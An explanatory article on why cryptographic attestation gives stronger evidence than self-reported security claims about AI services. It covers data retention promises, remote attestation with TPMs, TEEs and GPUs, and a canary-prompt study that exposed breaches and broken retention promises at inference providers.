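# Cryptographic Attestation and Self-Reported Compliance in AI Security

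## What is the difference between a compliance claim and integrity-bound evidence?

Companies that build or host AI systems may say that they do not keep customers' prompts, that a filter checks every answer, or that outsiders cannot copy the model. A customer or regulator usually has to take the company's word for these security claims or rely on documents the company supplied. Cryptographic attestation instead provides a signed record of the software, file or setting in use. An outsider can check this record mathematically, and the check fails if anyone has altered the record.

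One example of a compliance claim is "we do not store your prompts". In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request, which the industry calls zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's developer documentation lists limits on this promise. By default, the company keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and it excludes customer content from them only for customers it has approved. File uploads and fine-tuning jobs fall outside ZDR and can hold data until someone deletes it. Encrypted intermediate results may stay on the processing machine for up to 24 hours. If a scanner flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review whatever the customer's settings.

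Retention periods can also differ by model. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company by default keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days on its Fable and Mythos 5-series models, though some customers can get a temporary exemption. Eligible customers can still have zero data retention (ZDR) on earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's.

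Zero and thirty are both real retention settings, and a customer cannot tell from the model's answers which one applies. The company could support its claim by putting it in a contract or having an officer sign it. An auditor could inspect the systems and write a report. The computer that handles the prompts could also supply a record of the retention setting it has loaded.

### Controls, and claims about controls

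A security control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm to a system or its data. The *security control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives eight definitions, most of which describe safeguards or countermeasures that protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

AI companies use ordinary controls and a few specific to their business. In 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 controls around its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company restricts the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold them. Anthropic also described classifiers, a type of guardrail, that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful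 information. Logging and limits on data retention are also controls, but they conflict because a log that helps a company catch misuse also stores its customers' prompts.

Standards for all this are unfinished. In NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project still under way in October 2026, the institute is adapting its general catalogue of controls to AI components such as model weights and configuration settings. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.)

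A compliance claim is a statement that a control exists or that a company meets a rule. For example, outsiders know about Anthropic's two-person rule because Anthropic says it has one. Such a claim may well be true. Integrity-bound evidence, by contrast, is tied to the thing it describes, so that a change to either can be detected.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

Lawyers and engineers use the word "attestation" differently, and NIST's *attestation* entry gives both meanings. In the engineers' sense, hardware securely stores a set of measurements, a digital signature covers them, and the requester checks both the signature and the measurements. The other sense comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020, where attestation means issuing a statement that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated, and does not involve cryptography. Gaia-X's *Attestation* page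 reproduces the standard's notes, which use separate terms for statements a party issues about itself and statements from a third party, and add that the assurance gives no legal guarantee by itself.

The form in *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) is a good example of attestation in the legal sense. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it for companies that sell software to federal agencies. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signs a declaration that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently follows a list of practices, including multi-factor authentication in the environments where it builds software and automated checks for vulnerabilities. A wilfully false answer may be a crime. CISA estimated that the form takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete.

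The form identifies software by name, version number and release date, and has no field for anything computed from the software itself. The declaration stays binding for future versions until the company notifies the agencies that its practices no longer conform, so an executive can sign for code that nobody has written yet. This is reasonable for a promise about how a company works, but it means that no change to the software could conflict with the declaration.

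A declaration like this is a self-attestation, a compliance claim that a party makes and signs about itself. The word "attestation" alone is better kept for a cryptographically signed statement, which others can verify, about software, hardware or a file. In remote attestation, a machine proves to a distant party what software it has loaded. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes an "attester" that produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" that appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" that uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. For example, a hospital system might refuse to send health records to a computer that is not known to be in a good state.

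### Hashes, signatures, nonces and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, always produces a 256-bit hash, whether the file holds one line or a terabyte of model weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Designers build these formulas so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The hash that a system records when it loads code or configuration is called a measurement. The hash that a verifier expects from approved software is called a reference value.

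A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check fails if someone changes the message afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the message is correct.

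A nonce is a fresh random number that prevents replay, which means recording a valid answer and sending it again later. The verifier sends a new nonce with each question, and the machine being checked must include it in the message it signs. An answer saved from last week contains last week's nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove or change an entry without being detected. A typical log hashes its entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash, which the operator signs. Altering any old entry would alter the root, and anyone who kept an earlier root could show the discrepancy. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given entry is there. A log can help expose a company that tells different customers different things or later denies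 what it said, but it doesn't show whether the company's statements are true.

### One setting, three kinds of support

Suppose a vendor's AI service reads a configuration file when it starts, and the file contains the line retention_days=0. On Monday, a customer asks for evidence that the vendor stores no prompts. On Friday, an engineer changes the value to 30 and restarts the service, perhaps for a good reason such as investigating an attack.

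The weakest support is a typed statement, such as "Our retention period is zero days." Nothing connects the statement to the file, so when the file changes on Friday, the statement stays the same, and the customer learns of the change only if someone mentions it. A machine-readable statement has the same weakness. For example, when a customer's program queries AWS, Amazon's cloud business, about Claude Fable 5, AWS returns a data_retention field with the mode "provider_data_share". This helps customers block unsuitable models automatically, but as evidence it is no stronger than a sentence on a web page.

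If the vendor signs the sentence with its private key, the customer can be sure that it came from the vendor and that nobody altered it on the way. If a reseller changed a signed "30 days" to "zero days" to win a sale, the signature check would fail. But the vendor's signature over "zero days" is still valid on Friday, even though the file has changed, because the signature covers only the sentence. The sentence may even have been false on Monday, if the compliance officer misread the configuration or lied about it.

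Adding a nonce proves that the vendor signed the sentence today, but not that the sentence is true. Adding a hash of the file to the signed sentence identifies which file the vendor is talking about, but the vendor chooses the file. The vendor could hash a copy with a zero in it while the service runs on another copy.

The third option removes that choice. A component that the vendor does not control, such as a security chip with its own private key, hashes the file that the service loads. The customer sends a nonce *n*, and the component returns the hash *h* and a signature over *h* and *n*. The customer checks that the signature matches the component's public key, that *n* is the number just sent, and that *h* equals the reference value, which the customer computed beforehand from a copy of the file with the zero in it. On Monday all three checks pass. On Friday the component signs the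 hash of a file with 30 in it, so *h* no longer equals the reference value. The vendor cannot resend Monday's answer, because the nonce would be wrong, and it cannot forge a new one without the component's key. It can refuse to answer, but the customer will notice.

| Event | Typed statement | Statement signed by the vendor | Hash of the loaded file, signed by an independent component |
|---|---|---|---|
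| Someone alters the message on its way to the customer | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
| The vendor changes 0 to 30 and restarts the service | Undetected | Undetected | Detected at the next check |
| The vendor sends an old answer again | Undetected | Detected only with a nonce | Detected by the nonce |
| The file still contains 0, but another program stores prompts | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |

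A hash mismatch shows that a file has changed, but not what changed. If the engineer had only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, the customer would have seen the same mismatch. With a one-line file, the customer could work out the new value by hashing every number from 0 to 365 and looking for a match. But a real configuration runs to many lines, so each time it changes, somebody has to obtain the new version, read it and approve a new reference value. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads privacy infrastructure work at OpenAI, counts software updates among the challenges of such systems but still argues that techniques like remote attestation give "stronger, auditable guarantees than from policy alone".

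Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a security claim about a hosted AI system contains two assertions: that some configuration had the claimed property, and that the customer is now dealing with that configuration. They call a claim "bound" if someone can later reliably identify the exact configuration from the name in the claim. A claim about "GPT-4o" is unbound if the name refers to one configuration in March and another in May, even if the claimant tested the March configuration impeccably.

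They tested this on the best identifier they could find from a provider, a string called system_fingerprint that OpenAI returned with some responses to indicate the configuration behind them. Between March and May 2026 they repeatedly sent the same prompt, with fixed settings, to six model names and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Some of the six were dated model names, which researchers and auditors widely treat as fixed. OpenAI has not published exactly what the string covers, so the models may have changed far less often than the fingerprints did. But an auditor who recorded the string in March could not have used it in May to establish that the system was the same.

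As Ristea and Mavroudis describe cryptographic attestation, any change to the attested configuration produces a different report, so the claim stays bound to the configuration. They note that the method does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. Such a provider is still signing its own statements, which is why the retention example includes an independent component.

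### Integrity and truthfulness

A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since its author signed it, but its contents may still be false. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Position*, which proposes "nutrition labels" for AI, signed files in which a developer reports things like bias measurements, energy use and the origin of training data. They write that a signature guarantees that the reported values are the ones the developer signed, but cannot guarantee that the developer tested the model on representative, unmanipulated data.

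Their sample label, for a fictional company that screens job applications, includes the field retention_days, with the value 30. The company signs the label with its own compliance key. The signature check would fail if anyone changed the 30 to a 10 after signing, but it would still pass if the company kept the applications for five years. The label also contains a hash of the model, but that hash has no connection with the retention setting, so the 30 is only a number that someone typed and the company signed.

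Wasi and colleagues want independent auditors to repeat the developer's tests on the same hashed data, so that regulators have to trust only the chain of verification and not the developer. This seems right for test scores, which a second party can reproduce. It works poorly for data retention, where there is no test to repeat and the auditor needs access to the machines. Their stronger argument is that a signature makes a false claim "provable rather than merely disputable", since the company cannot later deny having made it. This is an advantage over an unsigned statement, although somebody still has to find out that the claim was false.

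The signed hash from the independent component is stronger evidence, but for a narrower claim. It supports the statement "this service loaded this file" without relying on the vendor's word. To support "we do not store your prompts", a customer would also need evidence that the program obeys the setting and that no other program keeps a copy. OpenAI's fine print has several examples of what a single setting can miss. A file that contains retention_days=0 is compatible with both a 24-hour cache and an image held for manual review, and ruling them out would require evidence about the code that handles the cache and the images.

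## Why is a self-reported security claim weak evidence?

A security claim is evidence only if vendors are less likely to make it when it is false. Any vendor can easily write "we do not store your prompts", and some customers will not buy without that statement. A vendor that stores prompts therefore has nearly as much reason to make the claim as one that doesn't. A signed measurement from a component the vendor doesn't control is much harder to produce when the system has the wrong configuration.

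Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of 1,000 vendors have the control switched on. A customer who picks a vendor at random should start with a probability of 0.80 that the control is on. All 800 vendors claim to have it on, and so do 180 (90%) of the other 200, through dishonesty or by mistake. The claim is true for 800 of the 980 vendors that make it, so hearing it raises the customer's probability only from 0.80 to about 0.82.

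Now suppose the customer asks for an attestation, which a vendor without the control can forge with probability 0.01. All 800 vendors with the control supply an attestation, and so do 2 of the others. The probability that a vendor who supplies one has the control on rises to 800/802, or 0.998.

If *p* is the starting probability that a vendor has the control, and *f* is the chance that a vendor without it can still produce the evidence, the probability after seeing the evidence is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to two starting values of *p*.

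| Chance that a vendor without the control produces the evidence (*f*) | Result if the customer starts at 0.8 | Result if the customer starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (typed claim) | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 (attestation) | 0.998 | 0.99 |

A self-reported security claim barely changes what customers already believe, whereas a cryptographic attestation brings trusting and sceptical customers to nearly the same conclusion.

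The 0.998 is too high, though, because an attestation identifies the software but does not show that it enforces the control. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that an approved program could return the correct answer and still log the prompt to the machine outside the protected area. Suppose the attested software enforces the control only nine times in ten. The customer's probability then falls to 0.998 × 0.9, or about 0.90. The same discount lowers the figure for the typed claim from 0.82 to 0.73. Better hardware would hardly help, because even making forgery impossible would leave the attestation figure at 0.90. Improving the software until it enforced the control 99 times in 100 would raise it to about 0.99.

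A missing attestation is weaker evidence than a valid one, since a vendor with good controls may never have built the systems to prove that it has them. If only 30% of the vendors with the control could supply an attestation, a vendor's failure to supply one would lower the customer's estimate of the probability that it has the control from 0.80 to 0.74.

Bound evidence also stays useful after an audit ends. If the auditor publishes a reference value, customers' software can automatically check the vendor's system against it before each connection and refuse to send a prompt if the vendor has changed anything since the audit. By contrast, customers don't reread a vendor's privacy policy before every request. The vendor can also keep its code secret, because an auditor can read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the hash. Customers can then confirm that the vendor runs the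 reviewed code without seeing it, but they still have to trust the auditor's reading of it.

### The Dragos canary study

The 0.9 in the example is a guess, and real vendors may be more honest or more careful than it implies. In November 2026, the US security company Dragos published a test of some of their promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks*, by its chief research officer (Moore, 2026), reported breaches at three AI providers, stolen prompts, and ZDR settings that providers had ignored.

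KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Moore's team used canary tokens, which are bait that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Between July and November 2026, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and unique fake credentials, such as login keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts that logged all activity. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any attempt to use it showed that someone had read that prompt. Dragos could then look up the model, intermediary and privacy setting the prompt had used.

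The intermediaries matter because a prompt often passes through several companies. An inference provider runs models on behalf of customers. A router, such as OpenRouter, forwards a customer's request to one of many inference providers, some of which forward it again. To map these routes, Dragos put an image address in each request, so that any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. Each router wraps the error message from the next system in its own, so the team also sent slightly malformed requests to expose the chain through these layers. It traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify. McDaniel (2026) adds in *Dragos Canary Study* that one seller inserted about 1,000 hidden tokens (the word fragments that models process) into every prompt.

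The most serious finding was that attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took every one of the couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to the provider during a few short windows in late October. Some of these keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, no retention setting could have protected the keys, because such settings control only what the provider does with a request after receiving it.

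At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. This does not prove that the providers stored those requests, because an attacker inside a system can copy requests in transit even if the provider stores nothing. A real customer would still have been harmed. In some cases the attackers tried the stolen keys within hours, and they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS, including attempts to create new accounts. Someone also used secrets from two providers together from a single rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both.

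Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI inference could read prompts without breaking in. The marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, so these sellers listed models cheaply, turned on request logging and read the prompts they received. One person on a home broadband line in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on a test server. Dragos also found that a router's operator was forwarding some traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The operator later told Dragos that it had stopped. The sellers abused their access, but their logging made a security claim false only if they had promised not to log.

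The clearest evidence of a broken promise concerns a Chinese AI lab that Moore's post does not name. The lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. The same scraper fetched links from prompts sent through US companies that resell the lab's models. McDaniel writes that scrapers came back for planted links two or three days after a request, which they could do only if something had kept the links.

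In one case, somebody posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Within two minutes, six devices in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had told the provider only its first eight characters, so the rest must have come from a stored copy. The people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's complaint, but even then someone must have kept the link. KBY Technologies concludes that the people in the chat had a copy of the full prompt, although a stored list of links would have been enough.

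Unlike attestation, canary testing needs no cooperation from the provider. It also covers every company that handles the prompt, including those the customer has never heard of. A used canary is strong evidence that someone read the prompt. But the test can only catch a provider if someone reads the prompts and then does something visible with them. A provider could store every prompt for ten years and still pass if it never opened a link, and an attacker who recognised the canary would leave it alone. An unused canary is therefore weak evidence that the provider deleted the prompt.

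### What the providers disclosed

OpenRouter responded on 22 November. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed three providers, withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. It added that the tests had shown no breach of OpenRouter itself. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model, so a single provider can account for many of the 125. OpenRouter withdrew eligibility from some of them only as a precaution. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers breached.

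OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run canary tests continuously, and it requires "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. An assurance would be another self-reported claim, but repeated canary tests would give OpenRouter some evidence of its own.

On 26 November, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Dragos had identified the Chinese AI company MiniMax as the source of exposed user data. MiniMax had published an explanation two days earlier, which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises. The company said its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests OpenRouter had identified as ZDR, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had turned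 this mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from its logs. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

This account is plausible, since security software often scans links for malicious content. If so, one security control made a promise about another untrue, perhaps without the knowledge of whoever wrote the promise. But the explanation is also self-reported, and customers cannot check the deletion. As a precaution, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told its customers to treat any secret they had sent to any of three of those models as exposed.

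The workplace software company Notion paid Fireworks AI, an inference provider, to run models for some of its features. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data. In late October an attacker broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and reached Fireworks from there. When Notion investigated the theft, it found that Fireworks had broken its promise: "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used".

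Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how long it took to establish what data had been stolen from its supplier, Fireworks. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to include only synthetic test data from Notion. On 6 November, it warned that they might also have reached customer data. It did not confirm the full set until 8 November. That set contained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the affected workspaces had transcripts with no label showing who had written them. Although Notion had a written contract and a direct relationship with Fireworks, it learned only after the theft that Fireworks had retained the data.

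*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects more ordinary accidents that other providers described. At Together AI, an AI coding agent published an access token to a private repository, and outsiders used the token to download stored prompts and search them for credentials. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. Novita said that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, which customers had not expected. Even Phala, which runs models on attested hardware, reported that an attacker had been able to read requests on one of its servers.

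### Audits of resold models

Someone who buys access to a model through a reseller also relies on the reseller's word about which model is answering. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a reseller can profit by charging for a large model and running a small one. The customer sees only text, and a small model can also write fluent text.

Auditors look for this kind of substitution by fingerprinting. They send probe prompts that reveal a model's habits, such as how it refuses a request or what date it gives for the end of its training data. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers called vectors, which are close together when the answers are similar, and compares them with vectors from the genuine model. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the service fails the test.

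The anonymous blog post *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026) describes *Real Money, Fake Models*, a March 2026 audit of this kind by six researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security institute. According to the post, one service advertised OpenAI's GPT-5, but its fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another claimed to sell access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its model scored about 37% on a test of medical questions, compared with 83.82% for the real one. The post adds that 187 research papers had cited services of this kind, so some published results may describe a different model from the one the paper names.

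The post reports that 45.83% of 17 audited providers failed, but those numbers cannot both be right, because seven failures would be 41.2% and eight would be 47.1%. The smallest sample that gives 45.83% is 24, with 11 failures. The researchers may have run 24 tests, for example on several models at each of a few services, and seen 11 fail. That would be a serious result, but a few bad services could produce it, so it would not mean that nearly half of all resellers cheat. The post also mixes up the names of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by referring to a "GPT-5 Opus", so it is a poor source for exact numbers.

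A failed fingerprint test also doesn't prove substitution. The seller that added 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt might have failed one while running the model it advertised, because the extra text could change the answers. A drop from 84% to 37% on medical questions is harder to explain without substitution. Conversely, a reseller could pass the test by sending recognisable probes to the real model and everything else to a cheap one.

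### Lies, mistakes and break-ins

Whether a vendor lied or was mistaken matters for deciding what would help, though it may make little difference to a customer whose password has leaked. The 0.9 in the probability example covers both vendors that know they lack the control and vendors that wrongly believe they have it.

Someone seems to have lied when GLM-4-9B was sold as GPT-5, but it may have been a supplier rather than the company that charged the customer. Novita described its own case as a mistake. The MiniMax and Fireworks cases could be lies or mistakes. Engineers may have known that the systems kept data and left the promise uncorrected, or the people who made the promise may never have learned how the systems worked. The three breached providers may have told the truth about their retention settings but failed to keep intruders out.

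Attestation would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. If MiniMax had attested all the software that handled its requests, and someone had reviewed that software, the reviewer could have found the component that stored links. A measurement of the model server alone would probably not have revealed it. That measurement also would not have stopped an attacker from copying requests as they reached the provider, unless customers had encrypted their prompts so that only the attested machine could read them.

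None of the numbers from these cases is a general rate of false claims. The two-thirds figure for flagged prompts covers a single lab, where one scraper could account for a huge number of hits. The 125 endpoints include some that OpenRouter withdrew without specific evidence against them. Dragos found three breached providers, but the published accounts don't give the number it tested, and its tests would miss a provider that quietly stored prompts.

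Audits of resellers can give a clearer count of the services tested, but their samples can be unusual. *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You* also describes a study of 428 routers, led by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which 17 (4%) touched AWS canary keys and nine (2%) inserted malicious content into responses. But 400 of the routers were free services from public communities, and the researchers bought the other 28 through Chinese marketplaces, so the sample doesn't reflect the situation of a bank that contracts directly with a large AI company.

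Even a perfect survey of broken promises would give only the share of claims that are false, which is 18% in the example. It would not directly give the 0.9. To estimate that, a researcher would have to find companies that lack a control and count how many of them claim to have it.

### Legal liability

The risk of punishment for a false statement can make a self-reported claim stronger evidence. A customer can sue for breach of contract, a regulator can fine a company for deceiving consumers, and in the US the False Claims Act lets the government recover money from suppliers that knowingly make false claims for payment. Large AI companies also risk their reputations. If these risks made a vendor without the control only 10% likely to claim it, instead of 90%, then in the example a written promise would raise the customer's estimate from 0.80 to 0.98, providing most of the benefit of attestation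 without special hardware.

The objection is strongest for a specific promise in a contract with a large company. It is weak for an anonymous seller on a home internet connection, whom a customer may never identify, let alone sue. Its strength also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false claim earns a vendor $1 million and the penalty is $20 million. If the vendor expects a 2% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $400,000, so lying is still profitable. At 10%, the expected penalty is $2 million, which is more than the vendor would gain. Canary tests and fingerprinting can therefore make the law more effective, even though they catch only some offenders.

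Liability has less effect on honest mistakes. Suppose half of the 200 vendors without the control wrongly believe they have it. Even if the law stopped every deliberate lie, those 100 would still make the claim, and the customer's estimate could rise only to 800/900, or 0.89. The threat of a penalty might lead some of them to check their systems more carefully. But a declaration "to the best of my knowledge", like the one in CISA's form for software suppliers, gives an executive less reason to look for problems.

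A contract is still useful because it can cover the whole company, including backups and staff access, while an attestation covers only the software that someone has measured. A contract can also entitle the customer to compensation after a failure. A customer with sensitive data has good reason to want both.

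## How does a machine prove what software it is running?

In remote attestation, an independent hardware component signs a system's measurements. It signs only the measurements it holds and never releases its private key. The hardware manufacturer vouches for that key, so the customer relies on the manufacturer instead of the vendor.

RFC 9334, an informational IETF document rather than a formal standard, provides useful names for the participants in remote attestation. When a hospital sends health records to an AI service, the server is the attester, the hospital is the relying party, and a verifier checks the server's evidence on the hospital's behalf. The endorser, typically the maker of the server's processor, vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly. The verifier also needs reference values, usually from the software's publisher.

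One organisation can fill several of these roles. The hospital could run the verifier on its own computer, or forward the evidence to an outside service, which the IETF compares to an employer's background check. Or the server could get a signed result from the verifier in advance and show it to every customer, like a passport. This saves work for a busy service, but a result from this morning doesn't cover software the server loaded this afternoon. If the AI vendor itself runs the verifier, the hospital still has to trust the vendor.

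### Measured boot and the TPM

The oldest widely used form of remote attestation relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in most modern PCs and servers. It holds private keys and a set of registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only submit a measurement, and the chip then computes

new = Hash(old || measurement)

where || means joining two strings end to end.

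When a computer starts, its firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each component hashes the next one and submits the hash to the TPM before starting it. If the TPM's register starts at 0 and receives the hashes *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ in that order, it ends up holding Hash(Hash(Hash(0 || *m*₁) || *m*₂) || *m*₃).

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose the chip instead multiplied the old value by 3, added the measurement and kept the last two digits.

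| What the machine loads, with each measurement | Register after the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12), bootloader (45), kernel (30) | 12 | 81 | 73 |
| Firmware (12), kernel (30), bootloader (45) | 12 | 66 | 43 |
| Firmware (12), altered bootloader (46), kernel (30) | 12 | 82 | 76 |

A verifier that expects 73 would reject the other two machines. If the chip had simply added the measurements, the first two rows would both have ended at 87, and the verifier would have missed the change of order. Order matters because a component can tamper with anything that starts after it.

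A malicious bootloader can also report a false measurement of the kernel. With the toy formula, the altered bootloader could submit 27, which would bring the register from 82 back to 73, but with SHA-256 nobody can feasibly find a value that does this. The bootloader can still submit any value, but the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's own hash, and only a restart removes that record.

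The chain of measurements has to begin with code that nothing has measured, usually stored in read-only memory. The verifier accepts this code because the manufacturer endorses it.

The TPM answers a verifier with a quote, which is a signed copy of its register values and the verifier's nonce. The machine usually also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log and checks that they match the quote. It can then use the log to see which component changed.

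The verifier still has to know that the signature came from a real TPM, not a program imitating one. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, explains how two keys solve this. The manufacturer puts an endorsement key in each chip and signs a certificate for it, but this key can only decrypt. A separate attestation key signs the quotes. To connect them, the verifier encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key, and the chip decrypts it only if the attestation key is in the same chip. A machine that returns the right secret therefore shows that a genuine TPM holds both keys.

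Many PCs use secure boot, in which each component checks the next one's digital signature and refuses to start it if the signature is missing or invalid. Measured boot, which a machine can use alongside secure boot, starts every component and records what it started. If the author of a malicious driver gets it signed, secure boot can let it through, but measured boot would record an unfamiliar hash.

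A record doesn't stop an attack by itself, so Wisehart recommends making a machine unusable unless its measurements are right. The TPM can "seal" the machine's disk encryption key, releasing it only when chosen registers hold particular values. A company can also refuse to issue network certificates to machines that fail attestation.

Sealing makes updates awkward, since new firmware has a new hash and the TPM would withhold the sealed key. The usual solution is to let the TPM accept any values signed with a chosen key. Whoever holds that signing key can approve any software. Wisehart calls measuring every machine in an organisation "a tremendous undertaking", because it affects how the organisation builds and distributes everything from firmware upwards. Even then, the quote covers only what the machine loaded at boot, so it would not reveal an attacker who broke into a running program.

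### Keeping the operator out

A TPM can show that a cloud server started with approved software, but it doesn't hide a customer's data from the people who run the server. Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to divide each server into virtual machines, and the hypervisor can normally read every virtual machine's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written programs, as the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute recounts in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine, so developers can run ordinary software inside it. The AI company Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, written for customers of its own encrypted service, explains that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and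 isolates it from the hypervisor.

Intel and AMD both sell such processors, and AWS has a different design called Nitro Enclaves.

| System | What it isolates | What the signed report covers | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine, from the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff | The machine's initial contents, plus registers that software can extend later, as in a TPM | Intel |
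| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine, from the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff | The machine's initial contents and the processor's firmware version | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine with no disk, login or outside network connection, from the customer's own administrators and other programs | The enclave's software image, including its kernel and application | AWS |

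Intel or AMD normally signs reports for servers that another company runs, while AWS signs the reports for Nitro Enclaves and also runs the servers. An AI company that rents Nitro Enclaves can still give its customers evidence signed by AWS. But if Amazon sells the AI service, it signs the evidence for its own promise.

In all three systems, the user also trusts whoever wrote the software inside the TEE, and hopes that nobody with physical access to the server has tampered with the chip. The hardware removes the need to trust every administrator who could log in to the host.

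### Joining the processor and the GPU

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. During a request, the model weights, the prompt and the response pass through that memory. A report from the main processor (CPU) does not show whether the GPU protects them.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can therefore produce attestations too. According to *AI Attestation*, a page from Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, each GPU has a unique private key from manufacture. The GPU signs a report of its identity, firmware version, driver state and memory protection settings. NVIDIA publishes reference values for approved firmware and drivers. A customer can compare the report with these values locally or send it to NVIDIA's verification service, which returns a signed result. If the customer uses the service, NVIDIA is both the endorser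 and the verifier.

Valid CPU and GPU reports are not enough if they could come from different machines. Suppose a vendor runs a model on an unprotected GPU, where its staff can read the prompts. The vendor could still show customers two genuine reports with valid signatures, one from the server's CPU and one from a protected GPU in a different machine.

To prevent this, the measured software on the CPU can check the GPU's report and set up an encrypted connection to that GPU before sending it any data. It can also include a hash of the GPU's report in the data that the CPU signs. The IETF calls a system like this a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and sends it to the verifier. In a server with eight GPUs, the lead attester has to do this for all eight, since one unprotected GPU could expose the prompts.

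### One exchange, from nonce to acceptance

Suppose a clinic's program wants to send a patient's notes to a model that runs in an AMD confidential virtual machine with one NVIDIA GPU. The exchange could go like this:

1. The clinic's program picks a random nonce *n* and sends it to the server.
2. Inside the virtual machine, the program that serves the model creates a key pair. It keeps the private key in protected memory and will publish the public key *K*.
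3. The serving program passes *n* to the GPU, which returns a signed report *g*.
4. The serving program computes *d* = Hash(*n* || *K* || *g*) and asks the processor for a report. The processor signs the virtual machine's measurement *m*, its own firmware version and *d*.
5. The server sends the clinic the processor's report, *K*, *g* and the manufacturers' certificates.

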